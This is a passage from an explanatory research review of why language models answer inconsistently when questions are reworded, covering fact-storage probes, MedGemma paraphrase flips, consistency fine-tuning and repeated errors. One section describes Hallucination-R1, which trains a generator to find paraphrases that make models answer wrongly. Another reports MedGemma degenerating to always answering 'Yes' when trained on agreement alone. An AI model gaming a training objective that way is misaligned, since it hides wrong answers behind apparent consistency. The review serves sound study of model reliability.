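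To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information, such as a person's employer, from a model's hidden state. The model's layers stay frozen, apart from a small adjustment to how it represents the input tokens. If the probe succeeds at a certain word, the information was available by that point in the text.

In the model trained on single biographies, the probe predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy, close to guessing, before the words that introduce it. Accuracy then jumped to almost 100% at the last word before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the text before it, including the specific birth date, university and degree, and not to the person, so a question that contains only the person's name lacks most of that cue.

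With five varied biographies, the probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the biography mentioned any of them. The birth date no longer always came before the employer, so the name was the only cue that worked every time. A second kind of probe used only the name, and its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions across the different versions of the data.

A model can learn a fact from a single wording if its training data gives similar facts in several wordings. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and asked questions only about them during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them was unchanged. When Llama wrote more natural biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.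 The model seems to learn from the celebrities to associate facts with names, and then to store other people's facts the same way.

Real training data contains many varied biographies, so this problem is probably much less severe in large models than in the experiment's model. It is more likely to affect rare facts that the training data usually presents in the same format. For those facts, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model rewrite the documents before training. In some self-updating methods, the model writes its own restatements.

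A BERT-style model did poorly on most facts even when trained on varied biographies, because it learned to link a city to the state printed next to it instead of to the person. The inconsistency that Elazar and colleagues measured in BERT may therefore come partly from its fill-in-the-blank training.

### Questions asked in reverse

Even when a model can reliably recall a fact from a person's name, it may be unable to recall the name from the fact. In Part 3.2 of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) asked models trained on such biographies to identify a person from a fact, as in "Which person's attribute X equals T?". Accuracy was virtually zero with every prompt they tried, even when the model had stored the facts perfectly. GPT-4 had the same weakness.

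Researchers call this the reversal curse. In these biographies the name always comes first, so training gives the model practice in recalling Princeton from Anya's name but not the reverse. Reversed questions show how closely recall can follow the order of the training text, although they aren't paraphrases, since they ask for different information. Calderon and colleagues also included reversed questions in their recall test.

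### A memory tied to exact words

In an ordinary model, researchers have to infer which words cue a fact. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) uses a design that makes the cue explicit. An Engram model is a language model with an added lookup table. At each position, it converts the last two and last three tokens into table addresses and adds the contents of those addresses to the hidden state. To store a fact, Li writes the answer at the addresses for the end of one phrasing, such as "My favorite spice is".

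Li stored four facts this way in a model with 178 million weights and tested five phrasings of each. The right answer came first for 10 of the 20 phrasings. Li describes all 20 as held out, but they include the original phrasing of each fact. Without the four original phrasings, the score is 6 out of 16.

| Phrasing used to store the fact | New phrasings that worked | New phrasings that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
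| My doctor's name is Dr. | My GP is Dr.; My doctor is Dr.; My physician's name is Dr. | Who is my doctor? Dr. |
| My favorite spice is | None | My preferred spice is; I love the spice; My go-to spice is; The spice I like most is |
| Globex office hours start at | Globex's day begins at; Globex starts work at | What time does Globex open? At; Globex opens at |
| Stark Industries headquarters is in | The Stark headquarters is in | Stark is based in; Stark HQ is in; Stark Industries is located in |

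For the doctor and the headquarters, every phrasing that worked ends in the same three tokens as the original (the full stop in "Dr." probably counts as one). "My preferred spice is" shares only the last two tokens with the original, and it fails. The two phrasings that worked for Globex share only the word "at" with the original, so the lookup table probably doesn't explain them. The model may have guessed the answer, since an opening time is easier to guess than a favourite spice.

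When Li stored each fact under all five phrasings, the model got all 20 right. This shows that the table can hold several cues for a fact. It doesn't show that the model can handle an unexpected cue, because every phrasing tested was already stored.

Ordinary models have no such table, and the Engram test isn't evidence that they store facts by the last three tokens of a phrasing. But in both this test and the biography experiment, the fact is intact and the model produces it only after certain wordings. Five varied biographies let the model answer in a format it had never seen for that person, whereas five Engram entries cover only five phrasings and any others that end the same way.

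### A feature that changes with the wording

MedGemma-4B is a Google model with about 4 billion weights that answers questions about medical images. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked it yes/no questions about chest X-rays. The model has to get each answer from the picture, so a changed answer can't simply be a failure to recall a memorised fact.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a companion study by the same researchers, gives an example. "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" both ask whether fluid has collected around the lungs, but for one X-ray the model answered yes to the first and no to the second. The researchers measure such changes with the margin, the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" before it converts the scores to probabilities. The margin fell from 8.75 to −0.625, which means that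 the probability of "Yes", considering only those two answers, fell from more than 99.9% to about 35%.

A single number in a hidden state seldom has a clear meaning, so Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that breaks a hidden state down into features. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and an activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present. The sum of the directions, each multiplied by its activation, approximates the hidden state. The autoencoder has 16,384 features but is trained to use only a few at a time, about 77 per token here, which makes it practical to check which features change between two wordings. It was trained on a general Gemma model, but it also rebuilt MedGemma's hidden states with an error of less than 1%.

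The researchers collected 158 cases in which a paraphrase flipped the model's answer. At layer 17 of 34, feature 3818 was regularly among the features that changed most. In the pleural fluid example, its activation rose from 0 to 268.

To test whether the feature affects the answer, they removed its change from the paraphrase's hidden state and let the remaining layers run as usual:

patched state = paraphrase's state − (change in activation × feature's direction)

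In the pleural fluid example, this raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0, which restored the answer "Yes" and recovered 28% of the lost margin. Removing the change in randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average.

Across all 158 cases, patching recovered an average of 44.8% of the change in margin, but it restored the original answer in only 23 (15%) because a partial recovery often isn't enough to cross zero. For example, if a paraphrase moves the margin from 2 to −2, recovering 45% of the change brings it back to −0.2, and the answer is still "No".

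The researchers had picked the feature using the same 158 cases, which may make it look more important than it is. They then set it to zero for all 4,407 questions in a set of X-rays from Boston. The share of questions with at least one flip fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Setting random features to zero had no effect. Setting any one of the four other features that changed most to zero also reduced flips by at least 18% of the original rate, so more than one feature contributes to the sensitivity to wording.

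There is better evidence that the feature influences answers than there is for what it represents. *PSF-Med* interprets it as a response to formal wording, reporting high activation for "Is there evidence of X?" and activation between 0 and 50 for "Does this show X?". The companion study reports an activation of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) and zero for "Can you exclude pneumothorax?". It rejects the formal/casual interpretation and concludes that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about absence. Neither interpretation explains the pleural fluid example well, since both questions ask about presence in similarly formal language.

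### Training for agreement and accuracy

The companion study tried to repair the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices added beside each chosen weight matrix. The first compresses the input to a few numbers, 16 in this study, and the second expands them into a correction that the model adds to the original output. The researchers put these matrices in layers 15 to 19, around the feature they had found, for a total of 4.4 million trainable weights, or about 0.1% of the model.

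A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. An obvious choice for this problem is an agreement loss, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for two wordings of a question. The study used the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With p for the original question and q for the paraphrase, it is:

agreement loss = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

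This is zero whenever p and q are the same, whatever the right answer is. A model can therefore reduce it to zero on every question by always answering "Yes", as MedGemma did after training on agreement alone. To prevent this, the researchers added an accuracy loss that depends on the probability of the correct answer y in each wording:

accuracy loss = −log p(y) − log q(y)

The final training gave both losses equal weight. A few invented cases show how they work together.

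| Probability of "Yes" in the two wordings | Correct answer | Agreement loss | Accuracy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 30% | Yes | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| 90% and 90% | Yes | 0 | 0.21 |
| 99% and 99% | Yes | 0 | 0.02 |
| 99% and 99% | No | 0 | 9.21 |

A model that always outputs "Yes" with 99% confidence has no agreement loss, but it incurs a large accuracy penalty on every question whose answer is "No".

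The researchers trained the adapter on 500 pairs of questions about the Boston X-rays. They tested it on other questions from the same collection and on a Spanish collection with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers.

| Test set | Flip rate, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Average difference in margin, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, 158 questions | 14.6% → 4.4% | 84.2% → 82.3% | 1.63 → 0.33 |
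| Spain, 250 questions | 13.6% → 7.8% | 66.4% → 69.4% | 1.08 → 0.35 |

Accuracy on the Boston questions fell by three answers, too few to show that the repair did any harm. The drop from 23 flips to 7 is harder to attribute to chance. On the Spanish images, more than half of the flips remained.

The feature at layer 17 was a poor guide to where to make the repair. On a validation set, adapters in layers 0 to 10 reduced the average difference in margin by 86%, compared with 80% in layers 15 to 19 and 63% in the last layers. All three removed every flip in that set. The training would probably have worked without the feature analysis, although it did suggest leaving the image-processing part of the model unchanged.

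*PSF-Med* compares the adapter in layers 15 to 19 with one that covers all 34 layers. On its larger set of Spanish questions, the narrower adapter reduced flips from 13.1% to 7.5% of paraphrases and raised accuracy from 59.0% to 82.1%. The wider one reduced flips to 10.3% but lowered accuracy to 40.0%. Some of these changes in accuracy may reflect a shift towards "Yes" or "No" rather than a change in how well the model reads X-rays, since the narrower adapter's gain on the balanced Spanish questions was only 3 points.

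A model can also be consistent because it ignores the image. On one set of questions, the larger MedGemma-27B flipped less often than MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%). But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with a blank grey image, the larger model kept the same answer 85.0% of the time and the smaller one 66.4%. Some of the larger model's consistency seems to come from relying on the text of the question. This is a milder version of always answering "Yes", and it can't be detected from the flip rate alone.

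A simpler remedy is to rewrite each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" without changing the model. This reduced flips from 15.6% to 12.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. The number of remaining flips is surprising, because a model with greedy decoding should give identical prompts the same answer. Some rewritten questions presumably still differed, for example when one named a pneumothorax and the other a collapsed lung.

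### Two other ways to train for consistency

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models on multiple-choice questions. Each training example contained a question, a paraphrase, and instructions to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that the same option still held before answering. The examples also included the correct answers, so a model couldn't succeed merely by being consistent.

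Choi tested each question in three wordings, with the options in eight different orders. A model's accuracy on one wording is the share of the eight orders it gets right, and Choi calculated the standard deviation of this accuracy across the three wordings. The published score, XParaCon, is a logarithm of the average standard deviation. The table below shows that average converted back into percentage points, where a lower number means a more consistent model.

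| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: spread | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

All three models improved on both measures for general knowledge. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, and Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. Llama's large gains in consistency should be read with some caution, because Choi kept only questions on which the original Llama 3.1 8B had been inconsistent. Almost any change to its weights might make it look more consistent on those questions. The gains are small for the other two models, which were not used to select the questions.

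Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, focused on finding harder paraphrases. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, to train a model with 3 billion weights to reword factual questions. A paraphrase received no reward if a judging model, DeepSeek-V3, classified its meaning as changed. Otherwise, the reward was higher if the paraphrase differed more from the others and, in a second stage of training, if it made another model answer wrongly.

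These paraphrases also led to wrong answers from models that had played no part in the training. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 answered 54.9% correctly in the original wording. For 26.0% of those, at least one of five paraphrases led to a wrong answer. A single paraphrase did so 9.9% of the time. The 26.0% figure may overstate how easily ordinary rewording misleads GPT-5, because a generator that searches for wrong answers will also tend to find paraphrases that change the question's meaning without the judge noticing.

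Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases of this kind and tested it on new ones, with up to eight per question. The second test set, PopQA, also contains factual questions, none of which were used in training.

| Test set | Average accuracy | Right in every paraphrase | Right in at least one paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQuestions | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
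| PopQA | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |

The reliability gap on SimpleQuestions fell from about 32 points to 19. Results were similar when other models wrote the test paraphrases, so Qwen hadn't just adapted to one model's style of rewording.

All three methods combine agreement with correct answers, and they usually improve consistency without a serious loss of accuracy. MedGemma's flip rate fell the most in relative terms, but the model only had to choose between "Yes" and "No". Qwen had to produce the answer itself. Of the questions it could answer correctly in at least one wording, it still answered fewer than half correctly in every wording after fine-tuning.

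### What the wording changes

Researchers have offered several explanations for inconsistent answers. A model may have stored a fact that only some wordings retrieve. It may lack the fact and put together an answer from words that often occur with those in the question. Or the wording may contain clues about the person asking, such as which answer they expect.

If wording acts as information about the asker, it should push answers in the same direction across many unrelated questions. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many models became more likely to answer "Yes" to yes/no questions when the wording invited agreement, as with "isn't it?". A missing cue for a particular fact wouldn't produce such a general shift. Some of this tendency was present before the models were trained as assistants, so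 it doesn't come only from teaching them to please users.

The MedGemma results partly fit this explanation. According to *PSF-Med*, the model is more likely to answer "No" when feature 3818 is active. This looks more like a change in how much evidence the model needs to answer "Yes" than a failure to see the finding. Such a change is sometimes reasonable. *PSF-Med* treats "Is there X?" and "Is there any sign of X?" as equivalent, but a careful radiologist looking at a faint shadow might answer no to the first and yes to the second. Rewordings of this kind caused the most flips, at 25% to 35%. But the formality of a question has no bearing on whether a patient's lung has collapsed, so an answer that depends on it is a mistake.

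Swapping a medical term for a synonym caused the fewest flips, at 6% to 8%. If MedGemma mainly answered from associations with particular words, replacing "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart" should have mattered more than adding "any sign of". In a sample of 200 Spanish cases, the model's attention to the area where radiologists had marked the finding was 41% lower when its answer flipped. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this suggests that some wordings fail to direct the model to the relevant part of the image.

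Stored facts are harder to tell apart from word associations when the facts are memorised. The model trained on single biographies could complete the sentence about Anya's employer, but the name-only probe showed that it had stored the employer as an association with the preceding text rather than as a fact about Anya. Researchers can run similar probes on any model whose weights are public, but unless they control the training data, they can't tell whether the model learned the fact from a description or from a near copy of the question.

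Wording can also determine whether a model uses a fact it has stored. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. Without the false statement, most of the models gave the correct capitals. With it, changing only the form of the question changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points. This largest difference was for Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence to complete that began "Of course". The two forms aren't perfect paraphrases, since "of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge or has just been given, but the stored fact was the same in both.

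The fine-tuning results of Yu and colleagues suggest that stored facts and lucky associations both contribute to inconsistent answers. After training, Qwen3-8B answered many more questions correctly in every wording, but the share it answered correctly in at least one wording didn't rise. This is consistent with training making existing facts easier to reach without adding new ones. On SimpleQuestions, the share answered correctly at least once fell by 2.9 points, so the model no longer gave any correct answers to some questions it had sometimes got right before. Those earlier successes may have been lucky guesses, which became rarer as its answers became more uniform, or the fine-tuning may have overwritten weakly held facts. A storage test before and after training could distinguish these explanations.

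## Wrong answers that stay the same

Models sometimes give the same wrong answer in every random sample. Tan and colleagues measured how often these self-consistent errors occur and tested whether checks that don't rely on comparing answers can detect them.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

The researchers asked trivia questions (from TriviaQA) and science exam questions (from SciQ) to nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. When a model's default answer (from greedy decoding) was wrong, they used random decoding to draw 15 more answers to the identical question. They then used an entailment model to compare the meanings. They classed an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the default answer, and as varying if even one differed in meaning.

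Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but a greater share of its remaining errors repeat. Models of different sizes don't necessarily get the same questions wrong, since some errors that varied in a small model may have become consistent in a larger one, while others may have disappeared.

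A model can repeat an answer throughout this test without assigning it a probability near 100%. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If the choice is between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, this setting raises the likelier one to 94%. A wrong answer with that probability would appear in all 15 samples about 40% of the time (0.94¹⁵).

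### Why semantic entropy misses them

Semantic entropy is a common way to detect errors by resampling. The software draws several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Grouping is necessary because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts but the same answer. As *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out, a measure based on tokens would count that difference as uncertainty. If p is the share of answers in each group, the simplest version is:

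semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (natural logarithm) |
| --- | --- |
| All have the same meaning | 0 |
| Three meanings, given 5, 3 and 2 times | 1.03 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Tan and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give wrong answers lower error scores than right ones. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

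| Detector | What it uses | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | The probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-check | The model's own verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | The spread of meanings across ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | The model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

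Of the three detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting varying errors, but it was slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. Its AUROC on these ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and both sets of questions.

The definition of a self-consistent error nearly guarantees this failure. If every sample has the same meaning, the simplest version of semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value. Any right answer whose samples vary in meaning will score higher and so look more suspicious than the error.

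The other detectors are a fairer test because they don't measure agreement between samples. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, although the probe remained well above guessing. Its AUROC fell further, from 0.79 to 0.73, when the researchers trained it on trivia and tested it on science. The hidden states therefore contain some evidence of self-consistent errors, but less than of errors that vary between samples.

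### Using a second model as a check

To find more of these errors, Tan and colleagues added evidence from a second model, which they call the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer but doesn't write an answer itself. The researchers train another probe on the verifier's hidden states and combine the two probes' scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the verifier

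The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is chosen by testing different values on separate data. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the verifier, this cross-model probe raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the larger model knowing more. When Qwen 2.5 72B checked Qwen 2.5 7B, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's hidden states added nothing. But a Llama verifier with only 3 billion weights also helped. Its probe scored 0.81 alone, slightly below the 0.83 of Qwen 7B's probe, and the two together scored 0.85, so the small verifier must have supplied some evidence that Qwen's hidden states lacked.

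Tan and colleagues developed this method after noticing that different models rarely make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much more overlap when they compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

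These results are compatible because the percentages measure different things. Suppose one model repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions, and a second model gets 70 of them right. On 18 of the other 30, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, but it gives that answer in every sample on only 10. The models then agree on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, although only 10% of the first model's repeated errors are also repeated by the second. Multiple-choice questions also make matching errors more likely because they offer only a few wrong answers.

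Shared errors limit what a user gains by asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 95% of the time.

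Shared errors also make models less reliable as judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judging model overestimates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A second model is therefore most useful when it is more accurate than the first and makes different errors. Even then, their agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

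### Whether repeated errors survive a change of wording

Tan and colleagues resampled each question but never reworded it, so their results don't show whether a self-consistent error would persist under paraphrase. Some repeated errors depend on the wording. In Thomas and Thomas's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly misjudged paraphrases of theorems that it judged correctly in their standard wording. Resampling only those paraphrases would not have revealed this dependence.

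Other failures persist across many wordings. In Faghih and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 failed to correctly answer 23.7% of TruthfulQA questions in their original wording and 14.3% in every wording tested. About 60% of its original failures therefore persisted in every paraphrase. On SimpleQA, the same calculation gives about 82%. These figures are upper limits on the share of failures in which the model repeated the same wrong answer, because it may have given different wrong answers or declined to answer.

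*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 7 billion weights on medical questions, using greedy decoding and five prompt styles. Google's Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option in all five styles on 77 of 200 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. Hariprasad calls this "reliable incorrectness".

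In one of these questions, a 38-year-old woman has chest pain that wakes her at night and also occurs while she sits at her desk. This suggests Prinzmetal angina, caused by spasms in the heart's arteries. The correct treatment among the options is isosorbide dinitrate, but Gemma 2 chose propranolol every time. Propranolol is a common treatment for the more common angina that comes on with exertion, so the model may have responded to the chest pain and missed the details that distinguish the two conditions.

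In Hariprasad's results, Gemma 2's consistency was also a poor guide to its accuracy. The model gave the same answer in all five styles to 127 questions and got 50 of them right (39%). On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right 30 times (41%), so a doctor who relied only on the consistent answers would not have gotten more accurate ones.

However, the five styles changed only the instructions around each question. One told the model that it was a medical expert, and another asked it to answer as a physician taking an exam, but the description of the patient and the answer options stayed the same. The study therefore shows that an error can survive different instructions, but it didn't test paraphrases of the medical question. It also kept the options in the same order, so a preference for a particular letter could have produced some of the agreement.

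Changing the surrounding text can also cause a confident error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly and put an irrelevant introduction before them. One introduction was a child's request for help with a school project. The other described two students taking a difficult test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. The models then got some of the questions wrong, and 10% to 40% of those wrong answers met the researchers' threshold for high certainty.

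Some questions produced confident errors after both introductions. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error after either introduction had one after both, while random selections of the model's errors overlapped by only about 4%. But most of the confident errors appeared after only one of the introductions, and the models could answer all these questions correctly with no introduction. Starting a new conversation may therefore correct an error that would recur if the user asked again in the old one.

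### When the question or answer key is wrong

A stable "error" can also indicate a faulty test. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that, depending on the model, 60% to 75% of questions about causal relationships drew mostly the same wrong answer across paraphrases. The researchers concluded that many of these questions were ambiguous. Many of the sentences involved contained cautious phrases such as "may influence", which make it hard to tell whether the writer is claiming a cause. But a misunderstanding shared by the models would produce the same pattern, so agreement alone can't show that a question is ambiguous.

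*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On seven of them, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong option. For six of the seven, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. However, the answer key was right for most of the 160 questions that all 37 models failed.

### Models that agree with their own work

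Some software has a model write something and then review it. The review is more useful if the model applies the same standards in both steps. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models do this, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. In each test, a model must produce something with a particular property and then, in a separate prompt, judge or use it. For example, a model edits a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes correct, then has to choose that option when it answers the edited question. In another, it writes an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid.

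There are twelve such tests, some of which are easier to pass by chance than others. The researchers therefore adjusted the scores:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With a yes/no judgement, for instance, 75% agreement becomes a score of 0.5. These scores don't measure whether the model understands the concept correctly, because a model can write an invalid example and then judge it valid.

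Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these scores with how often the models repeated known medical mistakes. The mistakes came from MedMistake, a dataset that Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. Its developers had language models play doctors and patients, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find mistakes in the doctors' replies. For each mistake, Gemini wrote a short patient message likely to provoke it again. Of the 7,010 mistakes, the developers kept the 3,390 that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated. Medical experts confirmed 215 of these, including four duplicates.

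In one conversation, a patient with anxiety mentions taking ibuprofen. The model playing the doctor suggests an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, and says there are no major interactions, although taking the two drugs together increases the risk of bleeding in the stomach and intestines. Many of the other mistakes are also omissions, such as failing to ask about suicidal thoughts or to tell a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care. GPT-5.2, the best of the twelve models that Proniakin and colleagues tested, avoided only 53% of the mistakes.

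Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped mistakes by concept, such as triage or bleeding risk. The data contain one result for each model and mistake, and a model's score for triage is the share of triage mistakes it repeated. The researchers describe this as testing whether a model repeats a failure when the clinical situation takes superficially different forms. But the triage mistakes involve different patients with different symptoms, so the analysis doesn't test paraphrases.

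Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models that agreed more with their own work also repeated more mistakes, even after accounting for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their logistic regression, the coefficient for agreement was 1.116 (p = 0.036). If one model repeats 70% of the mistakes for a concept, this coefficient predicts that a model whose agreement is one standard deviation higher would repeat about 75%. They call this pattern the consistency dilemma, because developers want models to be consistent when they review their own work.

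The pattern appears only when comparing models. When the researchers compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a model's agreement on triage doesn't help predict its triage mistakes. The main result is based on about ten models, which also differ in age, developer and training, any of which could affect both scores. The exact number is unclear because the appendix describes removing Gemini 3 Pro from the medical analysis but still gives a total of ten. Controlling for exam accuracy does little to rule out differences in medical ability, because average accuracy was already 90%.

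The choice of mistakes may also matter. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro determined which mistakes entered the dataset, and both were among the models that Mancoridis and Hitzig compared. Proniakin and colleagues say this selection may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided only 20% of the mistakes.

The result depends heavily on one of the twelve tests. Without it, the coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.236). In this test, a model must answer a question correctly but leave a gap in its reasoning, then judge whether the reasoning is incomplete. Only "yes" counts as agreement. A model that says "no" may have overlooked the gap, but it may also have given a complete explanation despite the instructions and then judged it correctly. A model that tends to explain fully would therefore seem inconsistent, and it might also omit fewer safety warnings. This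 could produce the association even if consistency causes no mistakes.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to answer "yes". Because their data are observational, the two can't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe. But the data give no reason to expect that a model that approves its own work will make fewer medical mistakes.

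### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, or from biases that models pick up when developers train them on examples of good answers. They tested neither explanation. Misconceptions could explain why models from different companies share errors, since those models probably learn from much of the same text. Researchers could test this directly by training models on invented facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and varying how often a false version appears.

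Simhi and colleagues compared Mistral 7B before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant, using questions that each version could answer without the misleading introduction. The first token of the answer had a probability of at least 0.5 in about 20% of the original model's errors, and at least 0.9 in about 20% of the assistant version's errors. The assistant version's errors were therefore more confident, but this doesn't show that the training introduced the false beliefs.

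Hariprasad proposes another explanation for Gemma 2. Google trained this small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, so it may have copied the larger model's mistakes. This explanation is also untested, because the study didn't compare the two models' errors.

There is experimental evidence that an answer's position in a list of options can create agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that shuffling the options in Ding's study reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement had therefore come from a preference for certain positions. But position can't explain self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' experiment if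 the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

Althoubi tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes errors more alike. The experiment ran two sizes of Qwen 3 with reasoning on and off, without changing the weights. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, chosen at random, would match:

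probability of a match = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the total number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number of times the model gave the wrong answer a. For example, if a model gives one wrong answer six times and two others once each, the probability is 30/56, or 54%.

Reasoning increased this probability in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of questions and both model sizes. For the 8-billion-weight model, it rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 60% to 75% on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the increase might have come from a change in which questions they got wrong. Althoubi therefore compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

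Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so its effect on users is mixed. The share of questions on which a model got fewer than half of its eight answers right fell from 37% to 14% on average, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by asking again. Reasoning can strengthen a model's preference for a wrong answer, but it doesn't explain where that preference comes from. The models Tan and colleagues tested also made self-consistent errors, though they had no separate reasoning mode.

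## Patients' questions about treatments, asked with the same evidence

A model that answers from memory may recall a fact when a question is worded one way and miss it when the wording changes. To reduce the role of memory, Yun and colleagues put the relevant clinical trials in the prompt. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions that leaned towards or against a treatment. The models sometimes drew different conclusions from the same trials when the leaning changed, but they did so almost as often when they answered the same question twice.

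### One set of trials, two framings

The trials came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the available trials of a treatment and have a reputation as the most dependable summaries in medicine. A small model extracted the treatment and the condition from 368 reviews, and the researchers inserted these terms into question templates. Each prompt contained the abstracts of the trials in one review, about five on average, and an instruction to cite them in a 150-word answer. The questions for the review of caffeine for asthma included these.

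| Question type | Positive framing | Negative framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | Does caffeine work for asthma? | Does caffeine not work for asthma? |
| Effectiveness | How effective is caffeine for asthma? | How ineffective is caffeine for asthma? |
| Scientific evidence | Do any studies show that caffeine is good for asthma? | Do any studies show that caffeine is harmful for asthma? |
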